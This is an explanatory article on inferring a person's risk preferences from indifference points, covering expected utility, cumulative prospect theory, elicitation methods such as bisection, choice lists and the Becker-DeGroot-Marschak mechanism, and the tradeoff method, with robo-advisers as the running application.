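# Inferring a person's decision model from indifference points, so that a machine can anticipate their choices

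## What a decision model contains and what one indifference reveals

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions to learn how they weigh what they might get against the risk of not getting it. Economists, psychologists and marketers use it to study choice, and programs use it to choose on people's behalf. One method is to adjust one of two options until the person no longer prefers either. Each such indifference point gives an equation about the person, and enough equations give a model that predicts choices they have not yet faced.

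Robo-advisers, programs that invest a client's money with little human involvement, need a model like this. Firms such as Betterment and Wealthfront introduced commercial versions in the United States between about 2008 and 2012. As *Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the client fills in a questionnaire about finances, goals and tolerance for risk, and an algorithm assigns a risk category that determines a ready-made portfolio. Some newer advisers hold a conversation instead. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) describes a language-model adviser that asks about the client's preferences and then discusses investments. *AI financial advice lifts demand for human advisors, says Vanguard* (Almazora, 2026) reported that the brokers Robinhood and Schwab were rolling out AI agents and assistants for investors.

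None of these programs starts with any information about how much risk the client wants to take. Asking the client directly does not work well. In a common portfolio formula, risk aversion is a number that multiplies the spread of the returns, and the program subtracts the result from the expected return. Wang and Wong (2026), in *PreFER*, point out that clients can state this number only if they fully understand what it means in the formula. Questionnaires don't ask for the number, but they measure risk aversion poorly. Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019), in *Robo-advising*, cite an experiment in which Yook and Everett gave the same investors six standard questionnaires and found low correlations between the results. According to *Agentic AI*, even the same risk label could lead to substantially different portfolios on different platforms.

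A record of the client's past choices is a limited guide, because any single choice may have been a mistake, as Alsabah and colleagues stress, and the record covers only options the client has faced. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, simulate an adviser that divides a budget among five funds and cash. Each division has 30 equally likely results, one for each of the previous 30 weeks of returns. There are infinitely many divisions, and the client has never chosen between any two of them. The adviser can still score any division by using a function that assigns each amount of money a number for how much it counts to the client.

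### Lotteries and indifference points

A lottery is an option that gives stated outcomes with stated probabilities. The notation (x, p; y) means x with probability p and otherwise y, so (100, 0.5; 0) is an even chance of $100 or nothing. A portfolio is also a lottery, with many more outcomes.

Most people would rather have a lottery with a 50% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, than $10 for sure, but would rather have $90 for sure than the lottery. Somewhere in between, the preference flips. An indifference point is the setting of an adjustable amount or probability at which the person prefers neither option. If the sure amount is adjusted, the indifference point is the lottery's certainty equivalent. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured certainty equivalents for 25 graduate students, and the median for this lottery was $36, well below the average payout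 of $50. If the sure amount is fixed and the chance of the better outcome is adjusted, the indifference point is a probability equivalent. For a client who finds $42 exactly as good as a 50% chance of $100, the probability equivalent of $42 is 0.5.

A decision model predicts which of two options a person will choose. Its value function, v(x), describes how much an outcome x matters to the person, and its probability weighting function, w(p), describes how much weight they give a stated probability p. The model also needs a reference point, which is the level from which the person counts gains and losses. Finally, it needs a noise rule, because people answer the same question differently at different times.

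Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, note that most machine learning work on inferring a person's goals from their behaviour assumes the person is risk-neutral. An adviser built on that assumption, with value measured in money, would price (100, 0.5; 0) at $50 for every client, including the median student, who would trade it for $36.

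### Expected utility

The older of the two main theories is expected utility. In this theory the value function goes by the name of utility function, u(x), and people rank lotteries by the probability-weighted average of utility:

EU(x, p; y) = p · u(x) + (1 − p) · u(y)

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the formula from a few consistency conditions. The person can compare any two lotteries, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. A small enough change in probabilities does not reverse a preference, and mixing the same third lottery into both options does not change which one they prefer. The formula weights each outcome by its probability, so the shape of u must capture the person's whole attitude to risk. If u flattens as amounts grow, the second $50 adds less utility than the first, and the person prefers a sure $50 to a 50% chance of $100.

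Real preferences often break these conditions. *The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) describes a person who prefers $100,000 for sure to a coin toss for $300,000, but prefers a one-in-a-million chance of $300,000 to a two-in-a-million chance of $100,000. With u(0) = 0, the first choice implies that u(100,000) is more than half of u(300,000), and the second implies that it is less than half. No utility function can satisfy both inequalities, even though neither choice looks foolish.

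### Cumulative prospect theory

Cumulative prospect theory resolves the conflict by letting a probability count for more or less than its face value. It also measures outcomes as gains and losses from the reference point, where v(0) = 0. For a lottery with two gains, x > y ≥ 0, the formula is:

V(x, p; y) = w(p) · v(x) + (1 − w(p)) · v(y)

In other words, the person is certain of at least y and has a chance p of something extra. Two losses follow the same formula, with x as the larger loss. If x is a gain and y a loss, each gets its own weight:

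V(x, p; y) = w(p) · v(x) + w(1 − p) · v(y)

Tversky and Kahneman allow separate weighting functions for gains and losses, but their two estimates were close, and using a single w keeps the formulas simpler. Cumulative weighting matters once a lottery has more than two outcomes, as portfolios do. The weight of a gain is then w(chance of getting at least that much) minus w(chance of getting more). In their example, a die roll pays $2, $4 or $6 on the even numbers and loses money on the odd ones, so the $4 prize has the weight w(1/3) − w(1/6).

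To use the theory one has to choose shapes for v and w. A common choice for v is a power function with an extra factor for losses:

v(x) = x^a for gains, and v(x) = −λ · (−x)^a for losses

An exponent a below 1 makes each additional dollar count for less, and a factor λ above 1 makes losses count for more than equal gains. Tversky and Kahneman found a median exponent of 0.88 and a median λ of 2.25. In their raw data, the median student wanted a possible gain of $61 to accept an even chance of losing $25, and $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100. According to van Dolder and Vandenbroucke's *Behavioral risk profiling*, financial regulators encourage institutions to include loss aversion in clients' risk classifications.

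For w, Prelec derived this function from conditions on preferences:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^g), with g between 0 and 1

As g approaches 1, w(p) approaches p and the weights become those of expected utility. With a smaller g, the curve is flatter in the middle and steeper at both ends. The curve crosses the line w(p) = p at 1/e, about 0.37, whatever the value of g. Chances below that count for more than their face value, and chances above it count for less. At g = 0.65, a 1% chance counts as about 7%, an even chance as about 45% and a 99% chance as about 95%. With these weights, the model fits both choices in the $300,000 example if v(100,000) is between about 45% and 83% of v(300,000).

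Explaining the student data also requires something like w. The median certainty equivalent was $14 for a 5% chance of $100, nearly three times the average payout of $5, but only $78 for a 95% chance, below the average payout of $95. A utility function that flattens throughout puts every certainty equivalent below the average payout, so it can explain the $78 but not the $14.

Researchers have proposed many other shapes. Stott (2006) fitted 256 combinations of value function, weighting function and noise rule to experimental data. The best combination used a power value function, Prelec's weighting function and a logit rule, which makes the chance of picking an option rise smoothly with its advantage in value.

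The choice of theory can change what an adviser buys. Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*, compare a safe bet with a 95% chance of €20 and a risky bet with a 51% chance of gaining €50, a 44% chance of losing €5 and a 5% chance of no change. The averages are €19 and €23.30, so expected utility with u(x) = x ranks the risky bet first. Under cumulative prospect theory with a = 0.88, λ = 2.25 and g = 0.65, the safe bet scores about 12.1 and the risky one about 10.6. Brihaye and colleagues get the same order with a slightly different weighting function, and they note that most people take the safe bet. Expected utility can also explain this preference if the utility function flattens quickly enough, although they conclude that it cannot.

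### One answer, one equation

Suppose that a client finds $42 for sure exactly as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The two options then have the same value. The sure amount scores v(42), and the lottery scores w(0.5) · v(100) + (1 − w(0.5)) · v(0). Since v(0) = 0, the last term drops out:

v(42) = w(0.5) · v(100)

Under expected utility, w(0.5) is 0.5, so the answer means that the utility of $42 is halfway between the utilities of $0 and $100. If w isn't given, the equation has two unknowns, w(0.5) and the ratio of v(42) to v(100), so quite different models can fit it equally well.

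A preference reveals less than an indifference because it gives only an inequality. If the client had simply chosen a sure $50 over the lottery, we would know that v(50) > w(0.5) · v(100), which many models satisfy. The simulated adviser of Chen and colleagues works entirely with inequalities, under expected utility. It sets the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and that of the best at 1, then asks the client to choose between a sure amount r and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and otherwise the worst. The lottery's expected utility is p, so a client who takes the sure amount has u(r) of at least p, and one who takes the lottery has u(r) of at most p. An indifferent client would have u(r) exactly equal to p. Each choice narrows the ambiguity set, which contains all the utility functions consistent with the answers so far.

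In practice, the two kinds of answer differ less than the algebra suggests. Tversky and Kahneman inferred certainty equivalents from their students' choices between a lottery and various sure amounts, rather than asking the students to name them. Each of their "equations" is therefore a pair of inequalities with a small gap between them.

### Why the scale is arbitrary

A person's choices don't determine the zero or the unit of their utility function. Under expected utility, the client above has u(0) = 0, u(42) = 0.5 and u(100) = 1. Multiplying each utility by 200 and adding 50 gives 50, 150 and 250. The even chance of $100 then has an expected utility of 150, which is still the utility of $42. In general, replacing u with k · u + c, where k is positive, changes the expected utility of every lottery from EU to k · EU + c, because the probabilities add up to 1. The lotteries stay in the same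 order, so every predicted choice stays the same. This is why Chen and colleagues can set the two ends of the scale at 0 and 1 without losing anything. It also means that one client's utilities can't be compared with another's.

Cumulative prospect theory leaves slightly less freedom in choosing the scale of v. The reference point already has the value 0, so only the multiplier k remains open, and Prelec notes that w is uniquely determined. Adding a constant to v could reverse a predicted choice, because the weights of a lottery with both gains and losses need not add up to 1. At g = 0.65, the two outcomes of an even chance to win or lose $100 have weights of about 0.45 each, so a constant c would add only about 0.91c to the value of this lottery but the full c to the value of a sure amount.

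The noise rule must be adjusted whenever the unit of value changes. If v doubles, a logit rule's sensitivity to differences in value must be halved to keep the choice probabilities the same.

### From question to action

The whole process, for a client like this one, runs as follows:

1. The machine asks the client to choose between two options, and adjusts an amount or a probability in one of them.

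2. The adjusting stops where the client prefers neither option. Here that happens at $42, which gives one equation.

3. Further indifferences give further equations, and from these the machine estimates v and w. Suppose that it arrives at a = 0.88 and g = 0.74, which together reproduce the $42 answer.

4. The machine predicts choices that the client has never faced. With these numbers, a 25% chance of $200 has a certainty equivalent of about $47. The client should therefore take $55 over this lottery, and take the lottery over $40.

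5. The machine acts. A robo-adviser scores the available portfolios as lotteries and buys the one with the highest score. The adviser of Chen and colleagues comes back every four weeks with a question, revises the utility function if the client answers, and chooses a new portfolio either way.

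## How a single indifference point is found

There are four common ways to find a number like the client's $42, and the choice of method can change the number.

### Matching

The quickest method is matching, which takes only one question because the client names the certainty equivalent directly. Few people have practice at this, so the question must be worded to help them. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, asked people to imagine choosing between two operations. After two ordinary practice choices, participants considered every survival time from 0 to 100 years after the new operation, decided for each whether they would want that operation, and wrote down the "switching value" at which their preference changed.

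Even so, Wakker and Deneffe had to exclude nine of the 54 participants. Five gave answers that implied preferring less over more, three left gaps, and one could not answer at all. They attributed this partly to each question building on earlier answers. Another weakness of matching is that a careless number looks the same as a careful one. The method makes sense when there is time for only a few questions and the respondents are comfortable with numbers.

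### Bisection

Bisection replaces the hard question with several easy ones. The program offers the lottery against the midpoint of the range that could still contain the certainty equivalent, and each choice rules out half of that range. For a client whose certainty equivalent for an even chance of $100 really is $42, the choices go like this:

| Choice | Sure amount | Client takes | Remaining range |
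|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | sure amount | $0 to $50 |
| 2 | $25.00 | lottery | $25 to $50 |
| 3 | $37.50 | lottery | $37.50 to $50 |
| 4 | $43.75 | sure amount | $37.50 to $43.75 |
| 5 | $40.63 | lottery | $40.63 to $43.75 |
| 6 | $42.19 | sure amount | $40.63 to $42.19 |
| 7 | $41.41 | lottery | $41.41 to $42.19 |

The last range is 78 cents wide. After n choices, a $100 range shrinks to 100/2ⁿ dollars, so seven choices narrow it to less than a dollar and 14 to less than a cent.

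Bisection never returns to a range it has excluded, so every answer has to be right. Suppose the client mistakenly takes the lottery over $50 in the first choice. The range becomes $50 to $100, which excludes the true value of $42. The client then answers the other six questions correctly, taking the sure amount every time, and the final range is $50 to $50.78. The same mistake in the sixth choice would have led to a range of $42.19 to $42.97, which is less than a dollar too high. Six identical answers in a row are a warning sign, and the program can check for a mistake by repeating the first choice. A more thorough fix needs a statistical model of random answers.

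Bisection suits software, which can work out each question from the previous answer. Millisecond's *Certainty Equivalent Procedure (CEP)*, a computerized test for psychologists, uses a series of choices to estimate indifference points at seven probabilities. With seven choices for each, as in the table, that would take 49 questions. Bisection works less well if the experimenter pays out one of the choices for real, because a client who knows the rule can turn down $50 just to get an offer of $75.

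### Choice lists

A choice list puts all the comparisons on one page. Each row offers the same lottery against a different sure amount, for example from $100 down to $0 in steps of $10. Our client takes the sure amount in every row down to $50, then chooses the lottery from $40 down. The usual estimate of the indifference point is the midpoint, $45, which can be off by up to $5. Getting within a dollar takes either one list of about a hundred rows or a second list with $1 steps between $40 and $50.

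Lists are quick to fill in, and everyone can get the same one, so they work well on paper and in large surveys. They also expose some confusion, since a client who switches back and forth has clearly made a mistake. But the designer has to choose a range, and the range affects the answer. People tend to find an option more appealing when it is close to the middle of a set, which researchers call the compromise effect. In *Measuring and controlling for the compromise effect when estimating risk preference parameters*, Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) gave 550 participants choice lists with different middle options, and the participants' estimated risk preferences changed with the lists.

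### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism

Experimenters often pay out one randomly chosen row of a list, so that people have a reason to answer carefully. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism creates a similar incentive when the respondent states a single amount. The respondent owns a lottery and states the lowest price at which they would sell it. The experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as the stated price, the respondent sells at the drawn price. Otherwise they keep the lottery and play it.

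Respondents do best by stating their true value because the stated price determines only whether they sell, not how much they receive. Suppose the client whose certainty equivalent is $42 states $50 and the draw is $46. They keep a lottery worth $42 to them when they could have sold it for $46. If they state $30 and the draw is $35, they sell the lottery for $7 less than it is worth to them. Stating $42 avoids both mistakes, whatever the draw.

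This argument takes the possible draws one at a time. A better result at every draw makes the whole procedure better only if the client meets a condition from expected utility, that mixing the same third lottery into two options does not change which one they prefer. Probability weighting breaks this condition. Take a client with v(x) = x and Prelec's weighting function at g = 0.65, and suppose that the drawn price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. The client's certainty equivalent for an even chance of $100 is about $45.50. That is still the best price to state if they consider each draw separately, but if they treat the draw and the lottery as one large lottery, the best price is about $44. Paying out one random row of a choice list relies on the same condition.

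The mechanism also works only if people understand it. Researchers can test whether they do by having them sell something with a known value. Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, gave students a card that they could redeem for $2. The best price to state is $2, but only 16.7% of students came within five cents of it on the first try and 31.1% on the second. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, repeated the experiment and got lower rates, 7.9% and 13.5%.

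Cason and Plott concluded that some students had mistaken the mechanism for a first-price auction, in which sellers receive the price they state and should therefore ask for more than the card is worth. Drichoutis and Nayga (2019), in *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load*, tested this explanation with 269 students, about half of whom used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. The card was worth €5 and the drawn price lay between €0 and €8. A student who states the price b gets, on average:

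5 · b/8 + ((b + 8)/2) · (1 − b/8)

The first term covers draws below b, when the student keeps the card. The second covers sales, which bring in (b + 8)/2 on average. The total is highest at b = 5. In a first-price auction, a sale would bring in b instead, and the best price would be €6.50.

The students also had to memorize letters while they decided. Of the 66 with only one letter to remember, hardly any stated a price near €6.50, which counts against Cason and Plott's explanation. But only 7.6% stated a price within five cents of €5 in the first round, and 16.7% in the second. The 70 students with six letters to remember chose prices more or less at random. Weak incentives may be part of the problem, since the formula implies that stating a price €1 too high or too low costs only about six cents on average. The students also had no practice rounds for this task.

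The mechanism is most useful when respondents have a reason to misstate their price, as sellers often do, and there is time to teach them the rules. An adviser's clients need it less, because a false answer could get them a portfolio they don't want.

### Adjusting the amount or the probability

Matching, bisection and lists can all adjust the chance of winning instead of the sure amount. Both formats find indifference between the same two options and give the same equation, so they must produce the same utility function under expected utility, and also when probability weighting is added.

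Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, tested whether the two methods give matching answers. They asked people for a certainty equivalent and later for the related probability equivalent, or the other way round. They found serious inconsistencies in all four experiments. They showed that random errors can also produce a bias, but not the kind they observed.

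Their explanation is that the reference point shifts. When the sure amount is fixed, people may think of it as something they already have. An even chance of $100 then looks like a gain of $58 or a loss of $42. If the client from the previous section (a = 0.88, g = 0.74) saw the choice this way and had Tversky and Kahneman's median λ of 2.25, they would ask for a 66% chance of $100 before giving up the $42. A machine that assumes expected utility would then record u(42) as 0.66 instead of 0.5.

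Wakker and Deneffe also found that probability equivalents make people look more risk-averse. For each participant, they first found three outcomes with utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, using linked indifferences, which don't depend on how people weigh probabilities. The probability equivalents of these outcomes should have matched these utilities. For years of life, the averages across 20 people were 0.54, 0.70 and 0.88. For money, the averages across 35 people were 0.36, 0.56 and 0.79. Certainty equivalents came closer to the predictions, and for money the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

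Wakker and Deneffe suggest two causes. People may overvalue certainty, which would affect both formats because both include a sure option. They may also pay more attention to the quantity they adjust. If that quantity is a probability, the risk stands out and they demand better odds. The order of the questions could have contributed too, since the probability equivalents always came last.

Despite these problems, adjusting the probability is sometimes the only practical choice. It works for outcomes such as job offers or states of health, where there may be nothing halfway between two of them.

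### Choosing and pricing

The simplest use of a certainty equivalent is to predict that a person will choose whichever lottery they price higher, but this prediction can fail badly. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, gave 151 people lotteries such as a 94% chance of $4.75 and a 19% chance of $23.50, which have the same average payout of about $4.47. They made 16 direct choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, and also valued each of 12 lotteries using choice lists. A random half gave certainty equivalents, and the others gave probability equivalents, which are the chances of winning $24 (or a scaled-up prize) that they considered as good as each lottery.

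In the direct choices, most people took the safer lottery, but the certainty equivalents were higher on average for the riskier ones. Researchers call this a preference reversal. It disappeared when people gave probability equivalents, which were higher for the safer lotteries. The medians showed nearly the same pattern as the averages, so a few extreme answers can't explain the results.

The format can even change which theory seems to be right. *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks* (2017) describes an experiment in which 158 people chose between lotteries, priced them and rated how happy they would be with them. The most common choices violated expected utility in the same way as Prelec's $300,000 example. The most common prices followed the average payout, and the most common happiness ratings were consistently risk-averse. No one showed the violation in all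 three tasks.

### The pull towards the middle

Shubatt and Yang explain the reversals by how hard it is to compare a lottery with a price. A 19% chance of $23.50 is clearly worth something between $0 and $23.50, but it is hard to say how much. People who are unsure answer too close to the middle of the range. The middle is $11.75 for this lottery, far above its average payout, but only about $2.38 for the 94% chance of $4.75. The riskier lottery therefore gets the higher price. When people instead value each lottery by matching it to a chance of winning $24, the riskier lottery becomes the easy one to value, because it is almost the same as a 19% chance of $24.

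One way to measure how easy two options are to compare is to rank each option's outcomes from worst to best, find the average gap in utility between outcomes of the same rank, and divide the difference in expected utility by that gap. With u(x) = x, an even chance of $100 differs from a sure $42 by $8 in expected utility, and the average gap is $50, so the ratio is 0.16. Against a sure $90, the ratio is 0.8. It reaches its maximum of 1 when one option is at least as good as the other at every rank. In data from nearly 10,000 lottery problems, people chose differently when a problem was repeated in almost 30% of cases when the ratio was lowest and in about 16% when it was highest.

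A second experiment, with 302 people, compared the two formats over a wide range of probabilities. Certainty equivalents made people look risk-seeking for small chances and risk-averse for large ones, as in Tversky and Kahneman's data. Probability equivalents shifted the pattern in the opposite direction. This difference between formats weakens the case for the weighting function. A bias towards answers in the middle of the range could also have raised the median student's price of $14 for a 5% chance of $100, even if that student followed expected utility.

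The pull toward the middle can't explain all of the results, however. In Wakker and Deneffe's experiments, the outcomes with a utility of 0.75 got average probability equivalents of 0.88 and 0.79, which are further from the middle than 0.75. A reference point that shifts to the sure amount would push the answers in that direction.

One proposed remedy is to remove the sure option. In *Lottery Equivalents* (1986), McCord and de Neufville compare lotteries only with other lotteries, to avoid any special attraction of certainty. The format still matters, however. In *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2026) had 252 people value four pairs of lotteries using four yardsticks that all involved risk. The two lotteries in each pair had the same average payout. In one pair, the riskier lottery was a 2% chance of $30 and the safer one a 20% chance of $3. In another, the riskier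 was an 18% chance of $30 and the safer a 20% chance of $27. The table shows which lottery got the higher value on average.

| What people adjusted | Riskier lottery: 2% or 4% chance of $30 | Riskier lottery: 16% or 18% chance of $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize at a 20% chance | riskier | safer |
| Prize at a 50% chance | riskier | riskier |
| Chance of $30 | safer | riskier |
| Chance of $40 | safer | safer |

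Each format produced a different pattern, and random error alone is unlikely to explain the differences. If each format gives a person's true ranking more often than not, and the errors are independent, two formats should disagree at most half the time. But 73% of people ranked the pair with the 2% chance differently depending on whether they adjusted the size of a prize offered at a 50% chance or the chance of winning $40.

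Shubatt and Yang conclude that single valuations are unreliable, but that the difference between two valuations can still be informative if both are equally hard. They cite an experiment in which McGranaghan and colleagues first had people value lotteries in sure money, then multiplied all the probabilities by the same factor, including that of the sure money. Under expected utility, the answers should stay the same, but under prospect theory they should change. For example, a client with v(x) = x and g = 0.65 would value an even chance of $100 at about $45 for sure, but would find a 10% chance of $100 as good as a 20% chance of about $70. On average, McGranaghan and colleagues found practically no change. The usual pattern of high prices for small chances and low prices for large ones appeared both times, so the weighting function probably isn't its main cause in their data.

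Direct choices between lotteries are the safest starting point for a machine that will choose between portfolios. In Shubatt and Yang's model, difficult comparisons make these choices noisier but don't bias them. However, each choice gives only an inequality, so this method takes more questions. If there is only time to ask for prices, the designer can repeat a few of the questions in a second format and see how much the answers change.

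## Building value and weighting functions from linked indifferences

The client's $42 answer gave one equation with two unknowns, v(42) = w(0.5) · v(100). More certainty equivalents don't make the equations solvable, because each one adds another unknown, the value of a new amount. A machine can remove the extra unknown by assuming expected utility, which sets w(0.5) to 0.5, but if that assumption is false, the inferred value function will be wrong.

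Suppose that the client values money in proportion to its amount, so that v(x) = x, and values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $42 only because they weight a 50% chance as 42%. The machine asks two more questions and learns that the client's certainty equivalent is $17.64 for an even chance of $42 or nothing, and $66.36 for an even chance of $100 or $42. If the machine assumes expected utility, it assigns $17.64, $42 and $66.36 utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but their true values are 0.18, 0.42 and 0.66. It therefore infers a curved value function, close to x^0.8, when the client's is linear.

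The mistake matters when the machine predicts a choice with a different probability. The machine's curve implies that a 10% chance of $100 is worth about $6 to the client. If the client's weights follow Prelec's function with g = 0.39, which fits the $42 answer, that chance is actually worth about $25.

This bias also shows up in data. In *A tractable method to measure utility and loss aversion under prospect theory*, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2008) analysed the certainty equivalents of 47 graduate students. When they assumed expected utility, the median exponent of the utility function was 0.80 for lotteries with an even chance of the better outcome and 0.53 for lotteries with a two-in-three chance. A person's utility for money shouldn't depend on the probability in the question. Once they estimated a separate weight for each probability, the difference was no longer significant.

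### The tradeoff method

Wakker and Deneffe found a way to ask the questions so that the unknown weight cancels out. The interviewer chooses a probability p and two reference outcomes, r and R, with r smaller than R, and keeps all three fixed. The interviewer also chooses a starting amount x₀ above R. The client then names the amount x₁ that makes these two lotteries equally good:

(x₁, p; r) and (x₀, p; R)

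The client is weighing a better prize against a worse consolation prize. Under cumulative prospect theory, indifference means that

w(p) · v(x₁) + (1 − w(p)) · v(r) = w(p) · v(x₀) + (1 − w(p)) · v(R)

or, after rearranging,

w(p) · [v(x₁) − v(x₀)] = (1 − w(p)) · [v(R) − v(r)]

This equation is of little use alone, because it still contains w(p). But the next question puts x₁ in the place of x₀ and asks for a new amount, x₂. The right-hand side stays the same, so the left-hand side must too, and w(p) drops out:

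v(x₂) − v(x₁) = v(x₁) − v(x₀)

Each further question adds another amount, and the amounts are equally spaced in value. This series is called a standard sequence.

For example, a client might have v(x) = √x and give the probability a weight of 0.5, with reference outcomes of $0 and $4. If the starting outcome is $100, the first indifference requires 0.5 · √x₁ = 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 2, so √x₁ is 12 and the client answers $144. Each later answer also raises the square root by 2. If the weight is only 0.4, the client wants more in return for giving up the $4, and each answer raises the square root by 0.6 · 2 / 0.4 = 3.

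| | Answer at weight 0.5 | Its value | Answer at weight 0.4 | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | $100 | 10 | $100 | 10 |
| x₁ | $144 | 12 | $169 | 13 |
| x₂ | $196 | 14 | $256 | 16 |
| x₃ | $256 | 16 | $361 | 19 |
| x₄ | $324 | 18 | $484 | 22 |

The machine receives only the dollar amounts. In both cases it can assign them values of 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 without knowing the weight, and the resulting points lie on the client's true curve.

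The gaps between the amounts show the shape of the curve. Equal gaps would mean a straight line, but here they grow from $44 to $68, so each additional dollar counts for less. The machine can also test a formula before relying on it. If a client has a power value function, doubling every amount in a standard sequence leaves the amounts equally spaced in value. So if $100, $144 and $196 are equally spaced in value for that client, $200, $288 and $392 should be too.

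The cancellation works only if the weight stays the same from question to question. The amounts must therefore be all gains or all losses, and the prize must stay above both reference outcomes, because a weight can depend on how an outcome ranks. Nobody needs to know the probability, so an adviser could say "if the market goes up" instead of naming a percentage, as long as the client gives that event the same weight every time.

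However, the client has to compare two risky options at once, which Wakker and Deneffe's participants found harder at first. The method also needs one more answer than the certainty-equivalent method does for the same number of points, and the interviewer can't choose where the sequence ends.

### Life years and money

Wakker and Deneffe tried the method in their experiment about two operations. The 54 participants, students and medical residents, imagined having one of two diseases without knowing which. With the usual operation, they would live five years if they had the first disease and six if they had the second. With the new operation, they would live only two years if they had the first, and they stated how long they would have to live with the second to make up for the loss. That answer replaced the six years in the next question. The participants learned only that about 66% of older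 patients had the worse disease, and that the share was probably lower among young people.

Besides the nine exclusions mentioned earlier, the researchers left out four people because no survival time was long enough to make them indifferent between the options in the final question. For the remaining 41, the average sequence was 6, 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The growing gaps mean that later years added less value. If expected utility held, certainty equivalents would have given the same three middle values, but they averaged 10.1, 15.2 and 21.4 years, which would imply a more strongly curved utility function.

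Forty-two finance researchers and economics students imagined investments whose returns depended on an election. The average sequence for the 13 researchers in the final analysis was 100,000, 215,000, 345,000, 503,000 and 709,000 German marks. The 23 students gave higher amounts, but their sequences had a similar shape once rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

This rescaling also lets us compare money and life years. In the standard sequences, the outcome halfway up in value lay 46% of the way along the range for life years and 48% for money, not a significant difference. With certainty equivalents, it lay at 39% for life years and 46% for money, a significant difference. The standard sequences suggest that the two value functions have similar shapes and that people treat risk differently when their life is at stake. Someone who assumed expected utility would instead conclude from the certainty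 equivalents that the value of life years flattens faster than the value of money.

Of 81 participants, 16 added the same amount at every step. This result calls for some caution, because they may have had a linear value function or may have found an easy way to get through the questions. But certainty equivalents are prone to shortcuts too, and 20 participants answered those questions by calculating the average outcome.

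### From a standard sequence to the weighting function

Once the machine has a standard sequence, it can also measure how much probabilities count. Abdellaoui (2000), in *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, added a second step to the tradeoff method. The client adjusts p until the lottery (xₙ, p; x₀), which offers the two ends of the sequence, is exactly as good as getting xᵢ for sure. This means that

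w(p) = [v(xᵢ) − v(x₀)] / [v(xₙ) − v(x₀)] = i/n

The last equality holds because xᵢ is i equal steps above x₀ and xₙ is n steps above it. In the example, the client considers a lottery between $324 and $100. The chance of $324 that makes the lottery as good as $144 for sure has a weight of 1/4. The weight is 1/2 for $196 and 3/4 for $256.

If the client's weights follow Prelec's function with g = 0.65, the three answers are about 19%, 57% and 86%. Under expected utility they are 25%, 50% and 75%, so the questions also test that theory. Researchers call the method parameter-free because neither step assumes a formula for v or w.

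Abdellaoui used this method for both gains and losses. The value function flattened as gains or losses grew larger. A change in probability counted for more near impossibility or certainty than in the middle of the range, in line with earlier estimates that had assumed a formula. The weights were higher for losses than for gains. For an even chance, Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a weight of 0.46 for losses and 0.39 for gains.

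Bleichrodt and Pinto developed a similar method in 2000 for medical decisions. They also began with a standard sequence, but then joined its points with straight lines to get the values in between (Blavatskyy, 2006, *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*). They too found that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

The second step is more vulnerable to bias than the first because it asks for probability equivalents, and people tend to look too risk-averse when they give them. If a client asks for a 66% chance when their true weights would lead them to accept 57%, the machine records that a 66% chance has a weight of only 1/2. The weighting function can therefore be too low even when the standard sequence is correct.

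### Linking gains to losses

A standard sequence of gains doesn't measure how a person values losses. The machine can measure a second sequence for losses, but each sequence has its own unit of value, so the two sequences alone don't determine loss aversion, which depends on how losses compare with gains.

Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon link them with a single additional question. They begin with certainty equivalents for six lotteries over gains, all with the same probability, for example an even chance. They assume a power function for value and estimate its exponent a together with the weight w⁺ of an even chance. Six lotteries over losses give an exponent b and a weight w⁻. The person then chooses the loss L that makes an even chance of winning G or losing L exactly as good as nothing. The two sides of that lottery must cancel out:

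w⁺ · G^a = λ · w⁻ · L^b

The only unknown left is λ, the extra weight on losses, which had a median of 2.61. The researchers repeated the linking question with six different gains, and the medians, which ranged from 2.24 to 3.01, did not differ significantly. Of the 47 participants, 36 were loss-averse and six were gain-seeking. The other five would not risk any loss, so the method could not estimate λ for them.

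Kpegli, Corgnet and Zylbersztejn (2020), in *All at Once!*, point out that this measure depends on the unit of money if a and b differ. In this experiment, the median exponents were 0.86 for gains and 1.06 for losses, the median weights were 0.46 and 0.45, and the median participant balanced a gain of €1,810 with a loss of €980. These numbers give a λ of about 2.8 when amounts are in units of €10,000, but about 0.44 when they are in euros. The same behaviour therefore looks like strong loss aversion in one unit and the reverse in the other. Predictions don't change as long as the machine uses the same unit throughout, but λ alone is not a reliable way to compare clients. Using one exponent for both gains and losses removes the problem.

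An earlier method needs no formula at all. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*, find a gain that counts for exactly as much as a given loss by asking three linked questions. Suppose that a client has v(x) = x for gains, counts losses double, and gives an even chance a weight of 0.45. The answers are then:

1. Losing $100 for sure is as bad as an even chance of losing $222 or nothing.

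2. An even chance of winning $444 or losing $222 is as good as nothing.

3. Winning $200 for sure is as good as an even chance of $444 or nothing.

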